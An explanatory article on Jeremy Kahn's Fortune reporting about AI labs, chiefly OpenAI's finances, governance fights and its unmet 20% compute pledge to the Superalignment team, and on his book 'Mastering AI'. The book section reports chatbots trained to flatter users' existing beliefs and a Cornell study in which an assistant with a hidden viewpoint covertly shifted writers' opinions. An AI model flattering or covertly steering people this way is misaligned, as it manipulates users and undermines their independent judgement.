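# Jeremy Kahn's reporting on AI labs and his book "Mastering AI"

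## Kahn's career and his coverage of AI labs up to 2023

Jeremy Kahn is the artificial intelligence editor of *Fortune*, the American business magazine, and the lead author of its newsletter Eye on AI. He also wrote *Mastering AI* (2024), a book on the technology's risks and possible remedies. He covers the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for readers who mostly follow business. His work matters to debates about AI risk mainly because senior people at those labs talk to him, as do former employees who have fallen out with them. He has broken news about the labs' finances and internal disputes. He also argues for his own views in the newsletter, often within a few lines of the reporting, so anyone using his work as evidence has to separate the reporting from the opinion.

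According to Fortune's biography, Kahn began his career at the magazine in New York and worked there from 1997 to 2004. He was then managing editor of the political magazine *The New Republic*, from 2004 to 2006 according to Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. From 2007 to 2011 he reported from New Delhi. He then spent eight years at Bloomberg as a technology reporter and as a senior writer for *Bloomberg Markets* magazine. According to his speaker biography for the festival SXSW London, his beat there included AI. He returned to *Fortune* in 2019 as a writer in London. The magazine later made him AI editor, and he was to build a small team as a newsletter went from once to twice a week.

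He also co-chairs *Fortune*'s Brainstorm AI conferences, whose speakers come from the industry he covers. One of his November 2022 newsletters invited readers to the San Francisco event, offered subscribers a 20% discount, and promised executives from Apple, Microsoft, Google and Meta. He and his employer therefore have some interest in staying on good terms with large AI companies. Even so, in January 2022 he and Jonathan Vanian published an investigation of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, in which former employees described relentless pressure and a culture of blame. That March, *Fortune* ran his report of former DeepMind employees' allegations that the company had mishandled serious sexual assault complaints. These stories suggest that the conferences don't keep him from critical reporting, but two examples can't settle whether they ever soften his coverage.

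In January 2020, Fortune published Kahn's magazine feature on big tech's pursuit of human-level AI. Researchers usually call this goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. On 8 November 2022, after interviewing the linguist Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on stage, Kahn warned readers in a newsletter headline not to assume that generative AI would lead to AGI.

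### The FTX collapse and the money behind AI safety

A week later, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, Kahn reported in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022) that its founder had led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff. Bankman-Fried's philanthropic FTX Future Fund had separately pledged $160 million to various causes, including a lot of AI safety research. Some of the money was for conference prizes for teams that could detect dangerous behaviour emerging in neural networks. The fund had spoken of giving as much as $1 billion a year, but its leaders had now resigned and expected that it would not honour most of its current grants.

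Kahn explained the funding through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate where a donation or a career will do the most good. Some of its leading philosophers had come to give great weight to people not yet born, and so to existential risks, which in the AI debate means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Kahn reported that a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind belonged to the movement or shared its view of AI, as did several of the billionaires funding the labs. He therefore predicted that if the scandal discredited effective altruism, AI safety might lose donors and talented students might avoid the field.

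The part about grants held up. ABI, a bankruptcy institute, later summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. Anthropic was different because Bankman-Fried had bought shares in it, and selling existing shares doesn't take cash out of the company. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, bought Anthropic shares in the bankruptcy, and in November 2026 *Fortune* put its prospective gain at $35 billion. The movement's reputation doesn't seem to have discredited the whole subject, since within seven months the heads of the leading labs had signed a public warning about extinction.

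The same newsletter contains the clearest early statement of Kahn's own view. He told readers that researchers used "A.I. Safety" to mean stopping some future, very powerful AI from destroying humanity, and he gave "the alignment problem" as another name for it. Racist software and crashing cars, he said, came under "A.I. Ethics" instead. He thought the split unfortunate and argued that research into keeping AI from being racist ought to be at least somewhat useful in keeping it from killing people, since both are about getting systems to do what we want. The term "alignment" usually has this broader meaning of making AI systems pursue what people intend and not act against human interests.

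Kahn took a middle position on funding. He was "skeptical that AGI of the kind that could imperil civilization is imminent", and did not want safety to crowd out ethics. But he also did not want to be wrong and wake up in a world with AGI where nobody had spent anything on avoiding catastrophe. This argument for insurance holds even if the estimated danger is quite low, but it does little to establish how much to spend, which was what the two camps were fighting over. The ethics researchers complained that hypothetical threats were absorbing finite money and talent. Kahn conceded that they had a point "but only to a point". He gave no example of a technique that had served both purposes, which his case for ending the feud most needed.

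### The ChatGPT cover story

OpenAI released ChatGPT fifteen days after the FTX newsletter. Kahn (2023) reported the company's finances in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, the cover story of *Fortune*'s February/March issue, using documents that the magazine had seen. OpenAI projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against expenses of $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for other operations. Computing and data therefore made up more than three quarters of the spending. The industry uses the word "compute" for the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips called GPUs, that a lab needs to train and run its models. The price of compute explains much of what OpenAI did in these years.

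One of Kahn's figures looks wrong. He gives OpenAI's projected net loss, before employee stock options, as $544.5 million, but that is exactly the sum of the three expense items, with no revenue subtracted. Either the documents accounted for revenue in a way he does not explain, or $544.5 million was total spending and the loss was nearer $515 million. Either way, OpenAI was losing a great deal of money. It forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024, and the documents had no projection of when it might turn a profit. OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment on the figures.

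Microsoft was covering the gap. It had announced a $1 billion investment in 2019, had put in another $2 billion that nobody had disclosed until *Fortune* reported it that January, and was now adding up to $10 billion. Kahn set out how the profits would flow once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their capital:

| Stage | Microsoft's share of profits | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | Microsoft has earned back its $13 billion |
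| 2 | 49% | Microsoft has made a profit of $92 billion |
| 3 | None; its share reverts to OpenAI's non-profit | – |

The other venture investors and the employees were also entitled to 49%, until they had earned some $150 billion. OpenAI would need about $17.3 billion in profits to finish the first stage alone, and its revenue was then $30 million a year. "OpenAI is lending the company to Microsoft", Kahn wrote, for however long it took to make the money. The loan is his interpretation of the percentages in the documents. It's a reasonable description of the profits, but the non-profit's board kept ultimate authority over OpenAI's intellectual property.

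Kahn devotes much of the rest to OpenAI's change from a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI began in 2015, after a dinner in Menlo Park where Sam Altman, Musk and others discussed how to keep Google, which had just bought DeepMind, from monopolising AGI. The founders promised to publish their research and open-source their technology. Donors pledged $1 billion, but Kahn found from tax records that the non-profit had received only a fraction of it. Training large neural networks soon cost tens of millions of dollars, and the same records showed that the lead scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had a salary of $1.9 million a year. Altman and others concluded that a non-profit could not compete, so they set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment. Altman became chief executive in May 2019, and the first Microsoft deal followed in July.

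Kahn's sources disagreed about whether this changed what OpenAI cared about. Most of the critics spoke anonymously, citing non-disclosure agreements and a wish not to alienate powerful people. Several said the research agenda had narrowed to language models, and some of them linked this to pressure that came with Microsoft's money. One called the leadership's talk of safety "a fig leaf for business concerns". As an example, this person said OpenAI had limited access to its image generator DALL-E 2 for fear of misuse, then dropped the limits as soon as rivals released similar products. OpenAI replied that careful beta testing had given it confidence in its safeguards. Some former employees also told Kahn that the shift had helped drive out the dozen or so people who left in 2021 to found Anthropic.

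Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, denied on the record that safety had become a lower priority. He said that one team had been responsible for it before the Anthropic split, and that every team now was. Neither side gave Kahn anything an outsider could measure, such as a headcount or a share of compute. The DALL-E 2 episode is the nearest thing to a test, and its timing fits the critics' account without ruling out OpenAI's. The article does establish that by January 2023 several insiders were accusing the company of letting commercial aims override safety.

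Kahn expresses fewer opinions here than in the newsletter, and they show mostly in his tone. He called Altman's mission "quixotic" and remarked that a cynic might connect ChatGPT's release with the funding round then under way (OpenAI called the timing coincidental). He also loosely described AGI as "a computer superintelligence", though most writers on the subject distinguish the two. AGI would roughly match people, while superintelligence would far exceed them. The difference matters for safety because people can hope to check the work of a system at their own level but may have no way to check the work of one well above it.

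### The public warnings of 2023

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for more regulation of AI, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Kahn's report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), is an ordinary news story that doesn't judge the letter. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable and wanted governments to impose one if the labs refused, but they would allow work on existing systems to continue. Kahn pointed out that they had not defined how "powerful" a model was or explained how anyone would verify a halt. He partly addressed the first omission by noting that capability had tended to rise with a model's size and the number of chips used to train it.

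He updated the story the same day with reactions. Anthropic's spokesperson welcomed the debate but took no side. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called a moratorium "a terrible idea" because it would hold back useful applications and could not work unless governments enforced it. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that the signatories' focus on overly powerful AI fed the hype and drew attention from harms already happening. Kahn had given his own position on this dispute in the FTX newsletter, but he left it out of this story. The letter's contents fill most of the article, though the three outside experts he quoted were all critics of it. Musk, the most famous signatory, told a Paris conference in June that he had never expected anyone to agree to a pause, as Fortune (2023) reported.

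Kahn returned to the subject on 26 May with a special edition of Eye on AI, *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023). He opened by saying that the idea of AI exterminating humanity was controversial and that many experts considered the danger too remote to deserve attention. The headline was more favorable to the labs than the former OpenAI employees in his January story had been.

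Four days later the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Kahn's colleague David Meyer wrote a sceptical commentary in Fortune (2023), arguing that a sentence without policies suited lab chiefs who wanted to keep their options open, and that it might feed a moral panic. Kahn contributed an interview with Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who said he hoped the statement would prompt more thought about policies that could reduce the risks.

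Meyer also covered the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. There 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that, according to the news site Context, encouraged transparency and accountability from developers of frontier AI. For the summit, the government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted by the law firm White & Case, so the definition changes as the technology advances. Meyer, not Kahn, wrote *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (2023). Kahn wrote that month about the crisis at OpenAI, where the board had dismissed Altman. His article, which Fortune ran on 19 November, argued that Microsoft held "the trump cards" in the fight to bring Altman back, even though it had no control over the board on paper.

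## OpenAI's unmet computing pledge and the disputes over its governance

The board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, but he was chief executive again within days. That Sunday, before the outcome was known, Kahn (2023) explained in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* why the directors might lose even though they had full legal power to remove him.

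OpenAI's board had strong formal powers. The non-profit controlled the commercial company through a chain of holding entities, and none of the six seats on its board was open to anyone with a financial interest in the business. A 2023 Fortune article by a colleague of Kahn's reported that the investor materials the magazine had seen contained nothing like a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named executive leaves.

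But the board relied on others to fund OpenAI. Kahn cited a press report that Microsoft had so far handed over only a fraction of its promised $13 billion. OpenAI also trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres, and a worldwide shortage of GPUs made it hard to move elsewhere. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could threaten to withhold both money and computing power. OpenAI might have had a legal case against him, but the damage would have been done before it could sue. The venture investors had less leverage. They were negotiating to buy employees' profit shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and if they pulled out, the staff would lose a great deal of money and have a reason to threaten to leave.

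Kahn thought OpenAI's structure had been "basically a time bomb" since the 2019 deal with Microsoft. Altman had designed it to raise billions while keeping any one tech giant from controlling AGI. Kahn wrote that if the board took Altman back and resigned, that would prove the design had failed. Altman did return, and several of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Kahn's forecast was good, but his explanation, Microsoft's leverage, is harder to confirm. He listed threats that Nadella could make but did not report that Nadella had made any. OpenAI's staff also rebelled against the dismissal, which may have mattered as much as Microsoft's money.

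In *No one person should be trusted here*, Marcus called the article a "brilliant analysis" and repeated Kahn's bleaker remark on X that three organisations had tried to build AI independently of the tech giants and all three had been "subverted". Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, viewed the design more favourably. He told Fortune (2023) that the non-profit structure had been sensible for OpenAI's original strategy, and that the pressure to make money from the technology had perhaps been too great.

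### The promise of 20% and Kahn's report

Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also led the Superalignment team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, gave the team the task of working out how to control superintelligence. Because people won't be able to supervise such systems reliably, the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute". The research therefore depended on the most concrete promise in the announcement, which was to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

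Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members within the company. On 21 May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never kept its promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. The team had drawn on OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

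OpenAI's researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. Kahn's sources said management routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did publish research, notably a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

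The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after the November board crisis. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, so the team lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over its allocation. Another source said the group had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse. But if the team was already short of compute while Sutskever, its leader, still sat on the board, his loss of influence can't be the main reason OpenAI missed its target.

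Kahn's six sources all stayed anonymous because, they said, they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), or both. OpenAI had been making departing employees sign agreements that let it take back that equity if they criticised the company, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the equity. After the news site Vox revealed these terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, but readers cannot tell how many of them saw the budgets themselves and how many heard about them from colleagues.

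OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and neither did McGrew or Murati. The company also did not immediately answer Quartz, which followed up the story. It could easily have published a figure or explained how it was counting.

### What the promise required

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way of calculating the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth year. The following illustration shows how far apart these readings are. In it, all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equals 100 made-up units, and each year's share is spread evenly over the year.

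| Reading | Units in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four-year total | Owed after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
| 5% each year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 2% a year, then the bulk | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 1% a year, then the bulk | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 0.8 |

Under the most generous reading, OpenAI owed the team twenty times as much as under the least generous one. That reading adds up to 80 units, which makes sense only if the 100 units represent capacity that OpenAI could reuse every year, like a data centre. Under the other readings, OpenAI promised a fixed quantity that it could hand out at any pace.

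This weakens one inference readers might draw from Kahn's report, that OpenAI was already behind schedule. His sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. But only one of these interpretations of the pledge required close to that much within the first ten months. Under the others, OpenAI could have been on schedule, or at least could have claimed to be. The company gave up most of that defence when it disbanded the team, which could then no longer receive the large share due in the fourth year.

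The wording of the pledge also allowed OpenAI to count alignment work done outside the new team. In its announcement, OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute. Kahn described the compute as promised to the team, and its members seem to have understood it that way. The pledge's four years do not end until July 2027. By then, 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured in mid-2023 will probably be a small part of its total, and the company could say it had kept the pledge without anyone outside being able to check.

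The announcement gave no baseline in chips or hours, no timetable and no way to verify the pledge. OpenAI could therefore always say it would deliver in a later year, and the team could never name the date when the company had broken its promise. If OpenAI had promised one named team a fixed number of GPU-hours every quarter, a breach would have shown up in the first quarterly budget.

### Later evidence on the shortfall

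Part of Kahn's account was already on the record. Leike resigned two days after Sutskever announced his departure, and *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered his public explanation on 17 May. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. In the same series of posts, as Kahn reported four days later, he said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He gave no percentage, but he had co-led the team and complained under his own name, so his statement is better evidence of a shortage than any of the anonymous accounts.

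Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike before Kahn's article appeared. They thanked him, agreed that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work, and described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theoretical work for more powerful future models. That research strategy is defensible and might explain why the team lost out in the quarterly budgets, but the parts of the reply that Kahn quoted did not address the 20%.

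Nearly two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a figure in a long *New Yorker* investigation of Altman. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. The blogger thezvi quoted this passage in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of that compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips", so the percentage overstated what the team had. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. Tech Brew summarised the findings in the same way.

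In the units of the illustration, 1% to 2% over ten months comes to between 0.8 and 1.7 units. That would be at most a tenth of what the team was due at 20% a year, and between 20% and 40% of what it was due at 5% a year. It would match the two slowest schedules almost exactly. (OpenAI's total capacity was presumably growing, so the true amount may be somewhat higher. If the total had doubled, 2% of it would have given the team 3.3 units, still less than the 4.2 due at 5% a year.)

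So the figure alone doesn't rule out that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the final year. But the *New Yorker* also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that's accurate, OpenAI had no plan to catch up later, and Kahn's source who traced the shortage to the beginning was probably right. Leike told the magazine that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

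The two investigations agree closely, but they may not be independent. The *New Yorker*'s four sources could be among Kahn's six. The magazine also obtained notes by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but they can't provide independent confirmation because he had left OpenAI years before the pledge. The main finding, that the team got only a small fraction of the promised 20%, is still well supported by Leike's public complaint and the two sets of interviews. OpenAI seems never to have offered a competing number.

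An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon defended the company in a reply that thezvi also reproduced. The researcher wrote that the alignment team still exists and is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". In roon's view, teams usually dissolve because of the people involved, and the work carries on. The reply is relevant to whether OpenAI neglects alignment now, but it doesn't show that the company kept its promise to the original team.

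Besides Leike and Sutskever, Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and told Vox he had lost trust in the leadership. A larger and better-known figure comes from *Exodus at OpenAI*, in which Kahn's colleague Sharon Goldman (2024) reported in August that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. Her source was Kokotajlo, who said about 16 of some 30 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he admitted he could not speak for all of them. Some of the Superalignment researchers had moved to other OpenAI teams and were doing similar work there. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

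### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

Altman's return left in place the arrangement that Kahn had called a time bomb, and OpenAI soon tried to replace it. In September 2024, Fortune revealed that Altman was telling staff OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI publicly confirmed the plan in December. In May 2025, it retreated and said the non-profit would stay in control. Altman attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Fortune, 2025).

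Oreskovic (2025), not Kahn, wrote the Eye on AI edition about the retreat, *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*. Oreskovic doubted that the non-profit could exercise meaningful control over the company's daily business, and asked whether new investors might dilute its stake. That October OpenAI completed a version of the plan. Lima-Strong (2025), in *5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI's Restructuring*, reported that the commercial arm had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Microsoft held 27%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, and the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

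The *New Yorker* later reported that the foundation held a 26% stake and that all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. With a stake that size, the foundation can control the company only through special governance rights, and nearly all the people who would have to use those rights against management are also directors of the company. The 2023 rules, by contrast, had kept anyone with a financial interest off the board. Kahn's prediction that the old structure would not last has held up fairly well, although the non-profit still formally has final authority.

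Kahn wrote about the restructuring when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial in spring 2026. Musk had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a non-profit. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) recounts how Kahn set out the legal questions during the first week of the trial: whether the founders' early communications with Musk had created a formal charitable trust, whether the restructuring had violated it, and whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Kahn told readers that most legal analysts considered the case weak. He was surprised that it had come to trial, having long assumed that for Musk "the lawsuit itself was the whole point".

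In *What matters (or should matter), at the Musk-OpenAI trial*, Marcus thought this missed the important evidence, Brockman's diary. Few people had known what the diary contained, and Marcus believed the entries Kahn himself had summarised looked bad for OpenAI.

Musk lost on 18 May 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took two hours to decide unanimously that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS. The analysts Kahn cited had predicted the result, but the jury never reached the questions Kahn had laid out. Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission, so Marcus could still be right about the diary.

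### The "drama company" essay

A few weeks before the trial, on 7 April 2026, Kahn published his harshest assessment of OpenAI, *OpenAI is a drama company* (Kahn, 2026). He described a week of bad news and asked whether it would hurt the company's plans to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had bought TBPN, an online technology show, put it under its policy and communications chief, and reshuffled its top executives. The news site The Information had reported that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, privately disagreed with Altman's timetable for the share sale and doubted the need for $600 billion in spending commitments over five years. OpenAI replied that the two were "fully aligned" on the importance of access to compute.

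The *New Yorker* had also just published its investigation. Kahn wrote that it was hard to finish the article with any answer except no to the question in its headline, whether the world could trust Altman. He said the "overriding impression" was of "a borderline sociopath" with no compunction about lying to get ahead. That was Kahn's summary, although the magazine had quoted a board member who saw in Altman "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. In the next paragraph, Kahn wrote that investors "don't generally love companies run by pathological liars". He was treating an impression from someone else's article as an established fact, without adding any reporting of his own to support it. He acknowledged that many of the article's facts had already appeared elsewhere. One of them was the unmet computing pledge, which he had reported himself.

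Altman responded on his blog later that week, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he admitted to being "conflict-averse" and to handling himself badly in the dispute with the old board, and he apologised to people he had hurt. He does not accept that he is dishonest, and he had disputed several of the *New Yorker*'s accounts or told the magazine that he did not remember the events. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he later answered the charge that his concern for safety is a pose by saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

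Regardless of Altman's character, Kahn saw "serious questions" about whether OpenAI could go public in 2026, even though it had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it didn't go public, he thought it was unclear how long private investors would keep funding it. He wrote that a failure, or even a funding round at a lower valuation, might threaten the whole industry, which gave suppliers such as Nvidia a reason to prop the company up. He seems to have been right to doubt the timing, since a headline from 5 October 2026 on Fortune's *Sam Altman* topic page refers to "OpenAI's delayed IPO".

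## "Mastering AI": the risks it describes and the remedies it proposes

Kahn's book grew out of his January 2023 cover story on ChatGPT. He said in *Debunking AI myths*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, that people told him he should write a book after the story appeared. *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (Kahn, 2024), the newsletter that announced the book, lists interviewees including Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from OpenAI, Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg from Google DeepMind, and Amodei from Anthropic, along with dozens of startup founders, economists, philosophers, artists and executives.

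Kahn (2024), in *Mastering AI*, argues that AI can do more good than harm, but that the path to that outcome is narrow. It requires companies to design AI systems carefully, governments to regulate them, and everyone else to use them with care. He says AI differs from most earlier inventions in three ways. It is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so it affects almost every part of society. It is spreading faster, which leaves less time to adapt. And it competes with people at thinking, where they had no rival before.

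He also believes that AI mostly imitates understanding and creativity without having them, and probably always will. He concludes that it should extend human abilities and can't substitute for them. That doesn't follow as easily as he suggests, because an employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper needs accurate accounts and may not care whether the software understands them. Kahn takes the possibility of such replacement seriously when he writes about wages, and several of his remedies are meant to prevent it.

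### The risks he puts first

The chapters move from the individual mind to relationships, jobs, the economy, democracy and war, and end with human extinction. Kahn's announcement lists the dangers in much the same order. AI could weaken memory, critical thinking, writing and social skills. It could lower wages, concentrate corporate power and worsen inequality. It could also increase fraud, cybercrime and misinformation, erode trust and hurt democracy. He stressed that the AI of 2024 was already capable of all of this.

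In *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI's Impact on Our Future*, Kahn called the threat to people's own intellectual and emotional abilities the biggest risk. His interviews don't always match that ranking. When Masters of Scale asked what worried him most, he named paid promotion by chatbots, political disinformation, and chatbots' persuasive power. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), he described AI weapons as "truly terrifying" and among his greatest concerns. The ranking seems to be a judgement about which dangers deserve more attention, and he doesn't derive it from estimates of likelihood or damage.

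Kahn's argument about weapons, which he explained on a podcast run by the data company Alation, is less familiar than his others. If autonomous weapons replace soldiers at the front, destroying a few of the weapons will hardly hurt the enemy. An army then has more reason to attack the factories that build them, the supply of chips, the training of new AI models and the political leadership. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore push countries towards total war, which involves the whole of society. The argument assumes that armies can reach such distant targets and that fear of retaliation won't stop them.

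### Does AI erode skills?

Kahn starts from the idea that the brain strengthens the neural pathways people use and weakens the others. Chatbots give fluent, complete answers that rarely prompt people to ask where the information came from, whereas Google at least shows links. He worries most about writing. He says people find the gaps in an argument when they have to put it into sentences, so someone who gives a chatbot a few bullet points to write up skips much of the thinking.

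The studies he cites in *5 Dramatic Predictions* concern older software. People who navigate by GPS pay less attention to their surroundings, and younger people who never needed maps navigate far worse than older adults. People also remember less when they look things up on Google. The Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen found that people who solved problems with help from software came to depend on it and never developed effective strategies. His research is the most relevant because it deals with learning. The comparison between generations is weaker evidence, since older adults have also had decades more practice navigating.

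In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Risks of Too Much AI*, one of Kahn's interviewers, Shervin Khodabandeh of the consulting firm BCG, described a generative AI experiment that the firm ran with MIT, Harvard and Wharton on about a thousand consultants. Those who used ChatGPT did better than those without it at creative tasks, such as devising a campaign, but worse at business strategy, such as deciding how a company should enter a market in Southeast Asia. On strategy, the ChatGPT users had relied on the tool for something it did badly, and it reinforced their mistakes.

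Khodabandeh concluded that AI "will take critical thinking away", but the result he described shows only that people reason badly while they have the tool. Kahn claims that using AI will make people worse at reasoning without it. To test that, researchers would have to give a chatbot to one group and not to another, then later test both groups without AI. On the evidence Kahn and his hosts offer, over-reliance is a real problem, while lasting damage is a plausible guess based on GPS and search engines.

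Kahn told Masters of Scale that chatbots seem to help very lonely people, but that the studies compared talking to a chatbot with having nobody to talk to. He knew of no controlled study that compared chatbots with human friends, or that showed what happens when someone who already has friends adds an AI companion. He suspects such people will neglect their friends, because a chatbot makes no demands.

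Kahn suggests that people preserve their skills by writing the first draft themselves and asking the AI to criticise it, instead of treating it as a junior assistant, as they usually do. A company could also make its sales staff write a pitch without AI once a quarter, much as airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Kahn admits that AI companies have no incentive to discourage heavy use of their products, so employers and schools would have to enforce these habits.

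### The gains he expects, and the filter bubble

Kahn expects AI to raise productivity, give every student a personal tutor and speed up science and medicine. The tutor would ask Socratic questions instead of giving the answer. Students could study new material at home and do their exercises in class, where cheating is harder. In medicine he is most hopeful about new drugs, although he told Masters of Scale that no compound discovered by AI had yet reached phase 3 clinical trials.

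He thinks chatbots could have opposite effects on public debate. In *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think*, an excerpt from the book, Kahn (2024) warns that companies train chatbots to be agreeable, so they may confirm whatever a user already believes. Chatbots can also influence people without their noticing. When researchers at Cornell had people write essays with an AI assistant that had a hidden viewpoint, the writers' own opinions shifted towards it.

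But the same persuasiveness could break a filter bubble. Kahn suggests that regulators could require chatbots to challenge misinformed beliefs and show users other viewpoints and evidence. He also wants companies to disclose much more about how they train their models and to allow independent audits. He argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, should ban deals in which a business pays for a chatbot to recommend its products or endorse its views.

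The ban on paid recommendations is easier to defend, since users can't protect themselves from a deal they don't know about. Requiring chatbots to correct people is harder to defend, because somebody has to decide which beliefs are wrong. Kahn described this difficulty to Alation, citing a poll in which Anthropic asked Americans what principles its AI should follow. About two thirds agreed on a general set, while the other third vehemently disagreed. A government that ordered chatbots to correct its citizens would face the same division and have far more power over the result.

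### Jobs and wages

Kahn does not expect mass unemployment. In another excerpt, Kahn (2024) recalls that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that almost half of American jobs were at high risk of automation within two decades. An OECD study using a different method put the share of fully automatable jobs below 10%. He also cites a Deloitte analysis of 144 years of British census data, which found that technology had created far more jobs than it destroyed. Between 1992 and 2011, the number of typists in Britain fell by 57%, while that of management consultants rose by 365%.

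History is a poor guide if AI differs from earlier machines as much as Kahn says it does. He recognises this and gives the example of horses, which had only muscle to offer and found no new work once engines were stronger. He replies that AI won't match people at every cognitive task within the next few decades. He relies on research by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who divided 950 occupations into 18,000 tasks and found no occupation in which machine learning could do every task. But that finding depends on what machine learning could do at the time. Kahn was also less sure of the timetable when he told Masters of Scale that AGI was possible in ten or twenty years.

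Kahn's main economic fear is lower pay. Brynjolfsson explains the mechanism, which he named the "Turing Trap", in *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024). A machine that closely imitates a worker is a substitute for that worker, so it tends to push wages down. Workers who lose economic power may also lose the political power to do anything about it.

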